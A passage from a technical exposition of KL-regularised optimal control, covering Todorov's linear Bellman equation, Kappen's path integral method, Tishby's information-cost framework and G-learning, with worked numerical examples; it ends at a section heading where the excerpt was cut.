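The 2006 paper solves the maximisation with Lagrange multipliers. Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, a set of lecture slides, collects the two sums into one KL divergence, as in the proof of the Gibbs formula. The weighted form of that formula, with the passive dynamics as $p$ and $V_{t+1}$ as $f$, gives the answer at once. Todorov calls $z_t(s) = e^{\beta V_t(s)}$ the desirability of a state, and in terms of it the optimal probabilities are

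$$q^*_t(s' \mid s) = \frac{\bar p(s' \mid s)\,z_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{y}\bar p(y \mid s)\,z_{t+1}(y)},$$

which are the passive ones multiplied by the desirability of the next state and rescaled. Putting them into the Bellman equation leaves

$$V_t(s) = r(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'}\bar p(s' \mid s)\,z_{t+1}(s').$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the linear Bellman equation:

$$z_t(s) = e^{\beta r(s)}\sum_{s'}\bar p(s' \mid s)\,z_{t+1}(s'), \qquad z_T(s) = e^{\beta r(s)}.$$

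This is the multiplicative Bellman equation of risk-sensitive control, with the passive dynamics in place of a policy. Unrolling it to the last step gives

$$V_0(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}\big[e^{\beta R} \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big].$$

The left side is the most reward that a controller can achieve after subtracting the penalty for its interventions. The right side is the risk-sensitive value of never intervening.

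Suppose the system is one step from the end, $\beta = 1$, and the passive dynamics lead with equal probability to a state with final reward 0 or a state with final reward −2. The current state has no reward. Its desirability is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times e^{-2} = 0.568$, and its value is $\log 0.568 = -0.566$. The optimal controller moves to the better state with probability $0.5/0.568 = 0.881$. Its expected reward is −0.238, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.328 gives −0.566. Keeping the passive probabilities would give −1, and moving to the better state with certainty would give −0.693.

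Todorov also describes the KL cost as a payment. Before each transition, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, equal to the log ratio of its own probability to the passive one. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if that price is negative. In the example, it pays 0.566 if it lands in the better state and collects 1.434 if it lands in the worse one, so both outcomes are worth −0.566 after payment. The optimal prices always equalise the outcomes because $q^*/\bar p$ is $z(s')$ times a constant.

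Cliffworld fits this framework if the passive dynamics are a random walk on the grid. At $\beta = 1$, a controller that always takes the thirteen-move route receives a reward of 88 and a KL penalty of $13\log 4 \approx 18$. Its net value of about 70 matches the lower bound found earlier for the random policy's risk-sensitive value.

### Solving the linear equation

With finitely many states, the equation is $z_t = GPz_{t+1}$, where $P$ is the matrix of passive probabilities and $G$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $e^{\beta r(s)}$. Solving a finite-horizon problem takes one matrix multiplication per step. If the process runs until it reaches a terminal state, $z = GPz$ is a linear system with known values at the terminal states. Todorov solves it by starting with a vector of ones and repeatedly multiplying by $GP$. When rewards are never positive, the error shrinks exponentially, and in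 tests on random problems the number of iterations did not grow systematically with the number of states.

For a process that never ends, the equation becomes $\lambda z = GPz$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $GP$, and the optimal average reward per step is $\frac1\beta\log\lambda$. Howard and Matheson used the same eigenvalue to evaluate a fixed policy in risk-sensitive control. Discounting makes the equation nonlinear because it replaces $z$ with $z^\gamma$ on the right side. Replacing the discount with a random stop restores linearity only if the controller can also change the chance of stopping, which is a different problem.

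One use of the linear equation is to find shortest paths in a graph. The passive dynamics are a random walk along the edges, and every step before the goal costs $\rho$. The KL cost per step cannot exceed the negative logarithm of the smallest positive passive probability, so for large $\rho$ the step costs dominate and the optimal total cost divided by $\rho$ approaches the length of the shortest path. On a small grid, $\rho = 50$ gave every length exactly after rounding down. Todorov's later slides report the same test on a 2003 map of the internet with 190,914 routers and 609,066 links. The method overestimated some lengths by one when $\rho$ was too small, while too large a $\rho$ made some desirabilities numerically indistinguishable from zero.

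Todorov approximates ordinary decision processes, which lack KL costs, with problems that have them. For each state, he chooses passive dynamics and a state reward so that matching any original action's transition probabilities has the same cost as that action. This is possible if the actions' transition probabilities are linearly independent and all actions in a state have the same set of possible next states. The new controller can also choose transition probabilities that no original action produces, so its optimal cost is usually lower than in the original problem.

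Todorov tested the approximation on a grid with obstacles and random costs, where each action led to the intended neighbour with probability 0.8. The optimal values of the original problem and its approximation were almost proportional, with an $R^2$ of 0.986. In a machine-repair problem from the slides, the policy from the approximation had a cost 1% above the optimum, while a random policy had a cost 64% above it. The results are encouraging, but Todorov gives no bound on the error.

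The linear equation can also save computing time. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, report a test in which a car must park on a hill. Iterating the linear equation was 10 times faster than the standard method of policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, also standard, and all three methods controlled the car equally well. Z-learning estimates the desirability from sampled transitions without a model of the dynamics.

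### Kappen's path integral

Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), treated a state that moves continuously under noise, such as the position of a robot arm. In one dimension,

$$dx = \big(b(x,t) + u\big)\,dt + d\xi,$$

where $b$ is the drift of the uncontrolled system, $u$ is the control, and the noise $d\xi$ over a short time $dt$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 dt$. The controller receives a running reward $r(x,t) - \tfrac12 c\,u^2$ and a final reward that depends on where $x$ ends. The drift and the rewards for the state can be any functions, but the effort must have a quadratic cost.

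The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation is the continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. Writing primes for derivatives in $x$,

$$-\partial_t V = \max_u\Big\{ r - \tfrac12 c\,u^2 + (b+u)V' + \tfrac12\sigma^2 V'' \Big\}.$$

The maximum is at $u^* = V'/c$, and substituting it leaves a non-linear term:

$$-\partial_t V = r + bV' + \tfrac12\sigma^2 V'' + \frac{(V')^2}{2c}.$$

Now set $V = \frac1\beta\log\psi$, so that $\psi$ is the desirability. Its derivatives are

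$$V' = \frac{\psi'}{\beta\psi}, \qquad V'' = \frac{\psi''}{\beta\psi} - \frac{(\psi')^2}{\beta\psi^2}.$$

The squared terms in the HJB equation add up to

$$\frac{(\psi')^2}{2\beta\psi^2}\Big(\frac{1}{\beta c} - \sigma^2\Big),$$

which vanishes if $c = 1/(\beta\sigma^2)$. Multiplying the other terms by $\beta\psi$ gives a linear equation,

$$-\partial_t\psi = \beta r\,\psi + b\,\psi' + \tfrac12\sigma^2\psi'', \qquad u^* = \sigma^2\,\frac{\psi'}{\psi}.$$

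The Feynman–Kac formula, a standard result on equations of this type, expresses the solution as an average over runs of the uncontrolled system:

$$\psi(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_{u=0}\big[e^{\beta R} \,\big|\, x_t = x\big],$$

where $R$ is the return from time $t$ onwards. Physicists call such an average over whole paths a path integral.

The logarithmic substitution predates Todorov and Kappen's work. Kappen traces it to Schrödinger and its first use in control to Wendell Fleming in 1978. Dvijotham and Todorov credit Fleming and Mitter, who used it to connect control with the estimation of hidden states. Albertini and Runggaldier treated discrete-time, finite-horizon problems in 1988. According to Dvijotham and Todorov, nobody used the early results to solve control problems for over 30 years. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, identifies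 a precursor of the sampling method in Itami's work from 2001 to 2003, which applied random sampling to a path integral from quantum mechanics.

Kappen's method simulates many runs from the current state with no control and gives each run the weight $e^{\beta R}$. The average weight estimates $\psi$. The weighted average of the first noise increments, divided by $dt$, estimates the best control, so the controller pushes in the direction that noise first pushed the successful runs.

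Estimating the value from uncontrolled runs can be inaccurate when few of them succeed. Kappen illustrated this with a particle that must pass through one of two slits, at $-6 < x < -4$ or $6 < x < 8$, halfway through its run. Simulating the uncontrolled particle 100,000 times gave errors of up to about 6 in the value, because most runs hit the wall. Kappen then used importance sampling, steering the simulated runs along the best noise-free path through each slit and correcting their weights for the steering. With 100 runs per starting point, the largest error was about 0.1.

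For two narrow slits at $x = \pm1$, with $c = \sigma^2 = 1$ and a time $T$ left before the particle reaches them, the optimal control is

$$u^* = \frac{\tanh(x/T) - x}{T}.$$

At $x = 0.5$ and $T = 2$ this is −0.13, so the controller pushes the particle back towards the middle. At $T = 0.5$ it is 0.52, and the controller steers for the slit at 1. The change comes at $T = 1$. Before then, noise is likely to carry the particle towards one of the slits anyway, so it is better to wait before choosing one. A controller that ignored the noise would steer for the nearer slit from the start.

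Engineers now use a version called model predictive path integral control, which reruns the simulations over a short horizon at every time step and applies only the first control. Patil describes its use in aggressive driving, robot arms and drones. In one case, a four-legged robot updated its control 100 times a second from 30 to 50 parallel simulations, and braced its torso against obstacles without being programmed to.

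### The noise condition and Girsanov's theorem

The condition $c = 1/(\beta\sigma^2)$ costs nothing in one dimension, because it can serve as the definition of $\beta$. In several dimensions the effort cost is $\tfrac12 u^\top C u$ and the noise has a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ per unit of time. The condition becomes

$$C = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

and one number has to satisfy it in every direction. Control must be cheap where noise is strong and expensive where noise is weak. Where there is no noise, control must be impossible. If the control is a force, for example, it acts on velocity, so noise may disturb the velocity but not the position directly. Dvijotham and Todorov sum this up by saying that whatever the controller can do could also happen by chance, and vice versa.

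The condition makes Kappen's effort cost a KL divergence. Over a short time $h$, the uncontrolled state moves to a normal distribution with mean $x + bh$ and variance $\sigma^2h$. Control shifts the mean by $uh$ and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance:

$$\frac{(uh)^2}{2\sigma^2h} = \frac{u^2}{2\sigma^2}\,h.$$

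Multiplying by $1/\beta$ gives $\tfrac12 c\,u^2h$ exactly when $c = 1/(\beta\sigma^2)$.

Girsanov's theorem extends this calculation to whole paths in continuous time. Blumenthal and colleagues explain it by relabelling the noise. A path that the controlled system follows with noise $d\xi$ is also a possible path of the uncontrolled system, but with noise $d\xi + u\,dt$. Comparing the probabilities of the two noise sequences gives

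$$\log\frac{p_u(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\int u^2\,dt + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int u\,d\xi.$$

The KL divergence is the average of this under the controlled system. The second integral averages to zero, because the control at each moment cannot depend on noise that has yet to arrive. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u, p_0) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\int u^2\,dt\Big].$$

A steady push of $u = 1$ for one unit of time has a divergence of 0.5 if $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 0.125 if $\sigma^2 = 4$. Stronger noise makes the push harder to distinguish from random motion, so its KL penalty is smaller.

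Real machines seldom have costs of this form. Anderson, Das and Tanaka (2026), in *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control*, note that in aerospace, for example, engineers usually design controls to steer a system through known dynamics rather than to fight noise, so the fuel cost has no reason to depend on the strength of the noise. A common workaround is to set the control cost at the level that the noise implies, which overstates it and leads the controller to do too little. Another is to raise the simulated noise until it fits the control cost, which makes the controller too cautious. Neither change can lower the optimal cost, so the modified problem gives an upper bound on the real optimal cost. Anderson and colleagues search the valid compromises between these extremes for the lowest bound, reusing one set of simulated runs. Patil judged in 2025 that nobody had satisfactorily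 removed the restriction, and the new method still solves a modified problem.

### One minimisation over trajectories

Todorov's problem and Kappen's both penalise the KL divergence from an uncontrolled system. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, treat them together by choosing a distribution $q(\tau)$ over whole trajectories instead of one transition at a time. Let $\bar p(\tau)$ be the distribution under the passive dynamics and $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\bar p}[e^{\beta R}]$. The Gibbs formula's identity gives

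$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q,\bar p) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q,q^*), \qquad q^*(\tau) = \frac{\bar p(\tau)\,e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z}.$$

Maximising the left side is therefore equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q,q^*)$. Because the passive dynamics are Markov and the return is a sum over steps, $q^*$ is also Markov. Its transition probabilities are those Todorov derived. When the passive dynamics are a diffusion, Girsanov's theorem turns the same objective into Kappen's.

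Todorov had already noticed that the linear Bellman equation has the same form as the recursion for inference in a chain of hidden variables. If we apply the identity to the whole problem, we can compute the controls with any method for approximating a distribution over many variables. Approximate inference helps when the state has many parts that move independently under the passive dynamics and interact only through the reward, as with a team of robots. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of parts, but approximate inference can work with small groups of variables.

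Kappen and colleagues tested the idea on stacks of blocks arranged in a ring. At each step under the passive dynamics, the top block of a randomly chosen stack either moves to a neighbouring position or stays where it is. In the smallest task, the controller had eight steps to move a tower of four blocks from the first of four positions to the third. Exact inference gave equal probability to moving the first block left or right. The most probable plan spread the blocks out, one to each position, and then rebuilt the tower at the goal.

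Exact inference soon ran out of memory, needing about 15 gigabytes for four blocks on six positions over 11 steps. Belief propagation, a fast approximation that passes summaries of probabilities between neighbouring variables, solved every instance with four positions but failed to converge on larger rings. The cluster variation method, which tracks the joint probabilities of overlapping groups of variables, was slower but found a correct plan in every run. It also handled 40 blocks on eight positions over 80 steps, with a reward for gathering the blocks together instead of a set goal. This took about an hour per step and 27 megabytes of memory. The solution looked sensible, but the instance was too large to solve exactly for comparison.

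The second test was a version of the stag hunt. A hunter can catch a hare alone for a reward of 2, while a stag is worth 10 but takes two hunters. The passive dynamics are a random walk on a grid, and rewards depend only on the hunters' final positions. With two hunters on a 5 × 5 grid, each went for a hare at $\beta = 0.1$, and both went for the stag at $\beta = 10$. Belief propagation gave the same pattern for 10 hunters on a grid of 400 cells with 5 stags and 20 hares. All of them chose hares at $\beta = 0.1$, and at $\beta = 10$ they paired up for stags, except for a few who were too far away to reach one in the ten steps.

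The switch happened near $\beta = 1$ and was sharper in larger systems, much like a phase transition. Kappen and colleagues suggest that this helps explain how cooperation emerges. However, a single controller sets the joint probabilities for all the hunters. The test therefore shows when cooperation is best for the group, but not whether hunters who pursue their own rewards would cooperate.

### Combining solutions

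Because the Bellman equation is linear in the desirability, solutions to simple problems add up to solutions of harder ones. Dvijotham and Todorov consider problems with the same passive dynamics and the same rewards along the way, but different final rewards $r_T^{(k)}$. Suppose a new problem's final reward satisfies

$$e^{\beta r_T(s)} = \sum_k w_k\,e^{\beta r_T^{(k)}(s)}$$

for some non-negative weights $w_k$. Its desirability is then $z = \sum_k w_k z^{(k)}$ at every earlier state and time. The optimal transition probabilities are also a mixture of the old ones, but with weights that depend on the state:

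$$q^*(s' \mid s) = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,z^{(k)}(s)}{z(s)}\;q^{*(k)}(s' \mid s).$$

The one-step example is a mixture of this kind. One component problem requires the system to end in the better state, and the other in the worse state. Each has desirability 0.5. The final rewards of 0 and −2 give them weights 1 and $e^{-2}$, so the total desirability is 0.568, as before, and the first component contributes a fraction 0.881 of it.

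Kappen's control for two slits also has this form. The best control for reaching a single target is $(1-x)/T$ if the target is at 1 and $(-1-x)/T$ if it is at −1. Averaging these with weights proportional to $e^{x/T}$ and $e^{-x/T}$ gives the hyperbolic tangent formula. Near the middle, the two controls nearly cancel, so they hardly steer the particle toward either target.

This lets an engineer extend linear–quadratic control beyond quadratic final rewards. The engineer can solve several linear–quadratic problems with the Riccati recursion, then combine the solutions to solve a problem whose exponentiated final reward is a sum of bell-shaped peaks. Such a reward can describe several acceptable destinations, which a single quadratic cannot. With ordinary Bellman equations, by contrast, a weighted average of optimal solutions is generally not optimal for any problem of interest.

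### Why few controllers can choose the next state's distribution

All of Todorov's results assume that the controller can give the next state any distribution the passive dynamics allow. Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, point out that this assumption fails even for a linear system with Gaussian noise. The controller can shift the mean of the next state, but it acts before the noise arrives and so cannot reduce the variance. To produce an arbitrary distribution, it would need access to the noise in advance.

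Suppose a point starts at 0, noise with variance 1 moves it once, the final reward is $-\tfrac12x^2$ and $\beta = 1$. Todorov's formula gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½ as the optimum, with a value of $-\tfrac12\log 2 = -0.347$. A controller that pushes before the noise arrives cannot lower the variance below 1, so it does best by not pushing at all, and its value is −0.5. If the same total noise arrives in smaller pieces, the controller can correct for each piece before the next one comes:

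| Number of equal time steps | Best achievable value |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500 |
| 2 | −0.417 |
| 10 | −0.359 |
| Continuous control | −0.347 |

Kappen's continuous-time problems therefore avoid this difficulty when they meet the noise condition. Dvijotham and Todorov likewise note that when a diffusion is divided into short time steps, letting the controller choose arbitrary distributions stops making a difference as the steps shrink. This limit does not apply to a system that really moves in discrete steps, so the difficulty remains. It also remains for an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process with random transitions, because the agent chooses its actions but not their outcomes.

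Ito and Kashima keep the linear equation by changing the reference. The next state is a deterministic function $f(x,u)$ of the current state and the control, and the reference behaviour feeds random inputs $w$ into $f$ in place of $u$. Because the controller supplies the input, it can match or reshape that randomness. The best policy draws $u$ with density proportional to the density of $w$ at $u$ times the desirability of $f(x,u)$. It has to be random, since a deterministic choice would have infinite KL divergence from a continuous reference. The theorem requires as many inputs as state variables and a one-to-one relation between the input and the next state, and it allows no noise that the controller cannot control.

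## Tishby's information cost and the choice of the reference policy

Todorov and Kappen took their reference, the passive dynamics, from physics. Naftali Tishby's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem derived a KL penalty from the information needed to make decisions. An agent that acts differently in different states must use information about the state, and animals and small robots can process only a limited amount. The reference policy here is what the agent does by default, without using that information. The designer has to choose this default because physics does not determine it.

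### The information in a decision

The usual solution of a Markov decision process is the policy with the highest expected return, however much information it takes to carry out. Tishby and Polani (2011), in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, object that simple organisms can't support much information processing, and that a minimal robot may do well enough with a suboptimal policy that requires less of it. They measure the information a policy requires by treating actions as a code. In a maze where every junction is a roundabout, a driver either leaves or carries on at each exit, so any route is a string of binary digits. The length of the shortest string that leads from one place to another is the complexity of the decision. If behaviour is random or never ends, they use the expected number of bits instead.

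In Cliffworld, choosing one of four directions takes two bits, so the thirteen-move route to the goal takes 26 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats. The route therefore takes 18.0 nats, which is the KL penalty found earlier for always taking it when the reference is a random walk.

### Information-to-go

Tishby and Polani define the information-to-go of a state and action as the KL divergence of the agent's whole future from a prior in which every state and action is independent of the others:

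$$I^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{p(s_{t+1},a_{t+1},s_{t+2},a_{t+2},\dots \mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat p(s_{t+1})\,\hat\pi(a_{t+1})\,\hat p(s_{t+2})\,\hat\pi(a_{t+2})\cdots}\right].$$

They take $\hat p$ to be uniform over the states and $\hat\pi(a) = \sum_s \hat p(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ to be the policy's average over them. The probability of a trajectory is a product, so the logarithm splits into one piece per step, which gives a recursion like Bellman's:

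$$I^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a' \mid s')\left[\log\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{\hat p(s')} + \log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s')}{\hat\pi(a')} + I^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

The logarithm with $p$ measures how informative the environment's response is, and the logarithm with $\pi$ measures the complexity of the agent's next decision.

The aim is to achieve a given expected return with as little information as possible. A Lagrange multiplier turns this constrained problem into maximising

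$$G^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,I^\pi(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Physicists call this kind of combination a free energy, usually with the opposite sign. Its two parts obey recursions of the same form, so one backward pass can compute them together.

Each nat of information subtracts $1/\beta$ units of reward from the objective. For the Cliffworld route, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the penalty from 18 to 180 and lowers the net value from 70 to −92. Varying $\beta$ traces a curve of the best return for each amount of information, and the slope at the point for a given $\beta$ is $1/\beta$.

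Tishby and Polani computed this curve for a small maze in which every step before the target had a reward of −1. For small $\beta$, the policy was almost a random walk, which used little information and eventually reached the target. Larger values of $\beta$ gave more precise policies and shorter routes. In the limit of large $\beta$, the method finds an optimal policy and, if there are several, one that needs the least information.

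With a uniform $\hat p$, the term for the environment's response has the odd effect of penalising actions less when their outcomes are less predictable, because its average is the logarithm of the number of states minus the entropy of the next state. The agent would give up as much as $0.693/\beta$ of reward to replace a certain outcome with two equally likely ones. If the reference keeps the environment's own transition probabilities, they cancel in the log ratio, which removes this effect and leaves only the penalty on the decisions.

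### A fixed reference policy

In later work with Jonathan Rubin and Ohad Shamir, Tishby penalised only the decisions. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, describe this "control information" as the KL divergence of the policy in each state from a fixed reference that gives all actions equal probability. Let $\rho(a \mid s)$ be any fixed reference policy. The Gibbs formula, applied to the actions in each state, gives the optimal values

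$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \rho(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta G(s,a)}, \qquad G(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

and the optimal policy

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta G(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}\rho(b \mid s)\,e^{\beta G(s,b)}}.$$

Here $G(s,a)$ excludes the cost of choosing $a$, which $V(s)$ includes. The agent controls only its actions, so this recursion takes an ordinary average over next states, whereas the risk-sensitive recursion takes an exponential average over next states as well as actions.

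The optimal policy is random for any finite $\beta$. Tishby's talk *Future Information Minimization as PAC Bayes regularization in Reinforcement Learning* uses a PAC-Bayes bound to argue that such policies are more robust when the agent is unsure of the rewards.

A uniform reference policy can overstate the information that behaviour needs. Archer and colleagues give the example of a goal that is east or north of every state. Only two of the four directions are ever useful, yet the penalty is the same as if all four were. The reference policy should then favour east and north.

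### Optimising the reference policy

The best default is easy to find in a one-step problem. Suppose state $s$ occurs with probability $\mu(s)$, and the reference $\rho(a)$ cannot depend on the state. Let $\bar\pi(a) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ be the average policy. Splitting $\log(\pi/\rho)$ into $\log(\pi/\bar\pi) + \log(\bar\pi/\rho)$ and averaging gives

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\rho\big) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\bar\pi\big) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi,\rho).$$

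Only the last term depends on $\rho$, and it is zero when $\rho = \bar\pi$, so the best reference is the average policy. The remaining penalty is the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action reveals about the state. It is zero if the agent chooses actions in the same way in every state.

For example, a commuter chooses between two roads each morning. The left road is clear on 80% of days and the right road on the other 20%, and taking the clear road gives a reward of 1.

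| β | Reference | Probability of choosing correctly when left is clear | Probability of choosing correctly when right is clear | Expected reward | Penalty in nats | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 1 | Optimised | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 2 | Uniform | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| 2 | Optimised | 0.984 | 0.467 | 0.881 | 0.135 | 0.813 |
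| 5 | Uniform | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.653 | 0.863 |
| 5 | Optimised | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.460 | 0.901 |

At $\beta = 2$, both references lead to the same expected reward, but the optimised one needs less than half the information. The commuter uses less information by making more mistakes on the rare days. Below $\beta = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, the penalty on information is so large that the commuter always turns left without checking the traffic.

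The policy depends on the reference and the best reference depends on the policy, so the usual method alternates between two updates:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \leftarrow \frac{\rho(a)\,e^{\beta r(s,a)}}{\sum_b \rho(b)\,e^{\beta r(s,b)}}, \qquad \rho(a) \leftarrow \sum_s \mu(s)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which information theorists use to find the best compression of a signal at a given level of distortion. Each update maximises the same objective while holding the other quantity fixed, so the objective never falls. At $\beta = 1$, the commuter's default probability of taking the left road rises from 0.5 to 0.64, then to 0.74, and approaches 1.

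The two updates have the same form as the EM algorithm for the coins in a box. Here the states are the data, the action is the hidden variable, $\rho$ is the prior and $e^{\beta r(s,a)}$ serves as the likelihood. Once the policy is optimal for $\rho$, the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_s \mu(s)\,\log\sum_a \rho(a)\,e^{\beta r(s,a)},$$

which has the form of an average log marginal likelihood. Choosing $\rho$ to maximise it amounts to fitting a prior to data by maximum likelihood, a method known as empirical Bayes. The objective is concave in $\rho$, so the updates approach its maximum if every action starts with positive probability. An action that starts at zero stays there.

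With several steps, the policy also affects which states occur, so the data the prior is fitted to change as the prior adapts. For a given policy, the best state-independent reference is the policy's action probabilities averaged over the states the agent visits. An agent that always takes the thirteen-move Cliffworld route goes east eleven times, south once and north once. A reference with these frequencies lowers the penalty from 18.0 nats to 7.0, or from 26 bits to about 10.

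Tishby and Polani instead average over all states equally. They repeat the updates for the policy, the reference and the free energy until the three are consistent with one another. In their experiments this always converged to a single policy for any finite $\beta$, but they did not prove that it must. Archer and colleagues chose a reference that depends on the agent's actual behaviour.

*Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses a related algorithm in an example where Bob gives Alice directions across a grid but incurs a penalty for observing where she is. With no penalty, he sends her along a path on which he needs to know her location accurately, but when the penalty is high, he chooses a path that needs less precise directions.

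Economists have a parallel theory, rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced to macroeconomics in 2003 with mutual information as the cost. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) notes that rational inattention is equivalent to choosing the best prior in the KL framework, but keeps the prior fixed because the solution then has a closed form. In the study of movement, *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) treats the path from senses to muscles as a channel with limited mutual information. This limit favours frequent actions, as it does for the commuter.

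### G-learning

An information penalty can also help an agent that has no model of its environment and must learn from samples. The standard algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of each action's value. After a reward $r$ and a move to $s'$, it shifts the estimate towards $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.

The maximum makes this target too high on average, because the action with the highest estimate is often one whose error is positive. By Jensen's inequality, the expected maximum of unbiased estimates is at least the maximum of the true values. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the larger estimate averages 0.56. Later updates spread the error to other states, and the agent needs many samples to correct it.

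Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, replace the maximum with the free energy. With a learning rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, their G-learning update is

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,G(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\rho(a' \mid s')\,e^{\beta G(s',a')}\right).$$

For the two worthless actions, with a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, the upward bias falls from 0.56 to 0.21. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the logarithmic term becomes the plain average of the estimates and the bias disappears. But if the true value of one action is −2, that average is −1, which is below the best action's value of 0. Fox and colleagues argue from this that some intermediate $\beta$ must give an unbiased update, since the target changes continuously from too low to too high, but their proof does not show how to find it. In practice,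 they increase $\beta$ in proportion to the number of updates, so G-learning gradually turns into Q-learning as the estimates improve. The reference stays fixed, unlike in methods that penalise departures from the latest policy.

Fox and colleagues tested G-learning on an 8 × 8 grid with walls, where the agent could slide at random after any move. In one version every step cost 1. In another the cost had mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and in the noisiest the mean costs varied between 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 4. Each algorithm made 250,000 updates in each of 100 runs. By the end, $\beta$ had risen to 250 in the version with fixed costs but only to 25 and 12.5 respectively in the other two, where reliable estimates required more samples. In both versions with noisy costs, G-learning beat Q-learning and four other algorithms on bias, on error in the values and on the quality of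 the final policy. One of the four, Double Q-learning, was designed to reduce the same bias. However, Fox and colleagues used five preliminary runs in each setting to choose how fast $\beta$ increased.

In a separate test, the agent walked beside a cliff. Each step cost 1, a fall cost 5, and the agent made a random move 10% of the time to explore. Q-learning soon found the shortest path, along the edge, where random moves sometimes made the agent fall. G-learning kept the agent further away, because walking near the edge requires it to avoid one action. Ruling out one of four equally likely moves gives a KL divergence of $\log(4/3) = 0.288$. After 250,000 updates $\beta$ had reached only 0.25, so even then avoiding that move cost $0.288/0.25 = 1.15$ per step, more than the step itself. G-learning kept the agent away from the cliff even better than Expected SARSA, an algorithm that takes the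 exploratory moves into account.

These tests used small grids and a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Fox and colleagues reported only preliminary evidence that the benefits carry over to function approximation, which larger problems require.

### The free energy as a certainty equivalent

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun applied free energy to decision theory. Their 2012 paper, *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describes a decision-maker as a physical machine whose state changes when it computes. The machine's free energy is expected utility minus the cost of these changes, and if the cost is negligible, the theory reduces to maximising expected utility. Their earlier paper, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), derives the trade-off between utility and cost from axioms about choice. It starts from the observation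 that a real agent cannot search for the best action forever, because it loses out while it searches.

Suppose such an agent can choose between payments of 0 and 10, and by default picks each half the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, it does best to take the 10 with probability 0.993, which gives an expected payment of 9.93. The KL divergence is 0.653, so the information cost is $0.653/\beta = 1.31$, and having the choice is worth 8.63. A risk-seeking person with the same $\beta$ would put this value on a coin toss that pays 0 or 10. The agent here is risk-neutral, but it can change the odds by incurring the information cost. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes the free energy as a certainty equivalent, the sure utility that the agent would accept in place of making the decision and incurring its information cost.

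However, a KL divergence does not necessarily measure how much computation a decision takes. Suppose an agent must say whether a random thousand-digit number is even, and its default is to answer yes or no with equal probability. Answering correctly every time has a penalty of $\log 2 = 0.693$ per question. The penalty is the same if the question is whether the number is prime, although the calculation is far longer. If the default is optimised for each question, the harder question has the smaller penalty. The penalty for the even-number question stays at 0.693, but only about one in 2,300 such numbers is prime, so the best default for the prime question nearly always answers no, and the penalty for perfect answers falls to about 0.004.

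*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* acknowledges that many people treat the divergence as a generic proxy for processing effort. It also offers a narrower interpretation, in which the divergence limits how much information can pass through a channel to whatever carries out the action. This fits Tishby and Polani's concern with bandwidth, but the penalty does not include the computation needed to find the policy, which their own algorithm performs with access to every state.

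## How the two kinds of control match variational inference and maximum likelihood

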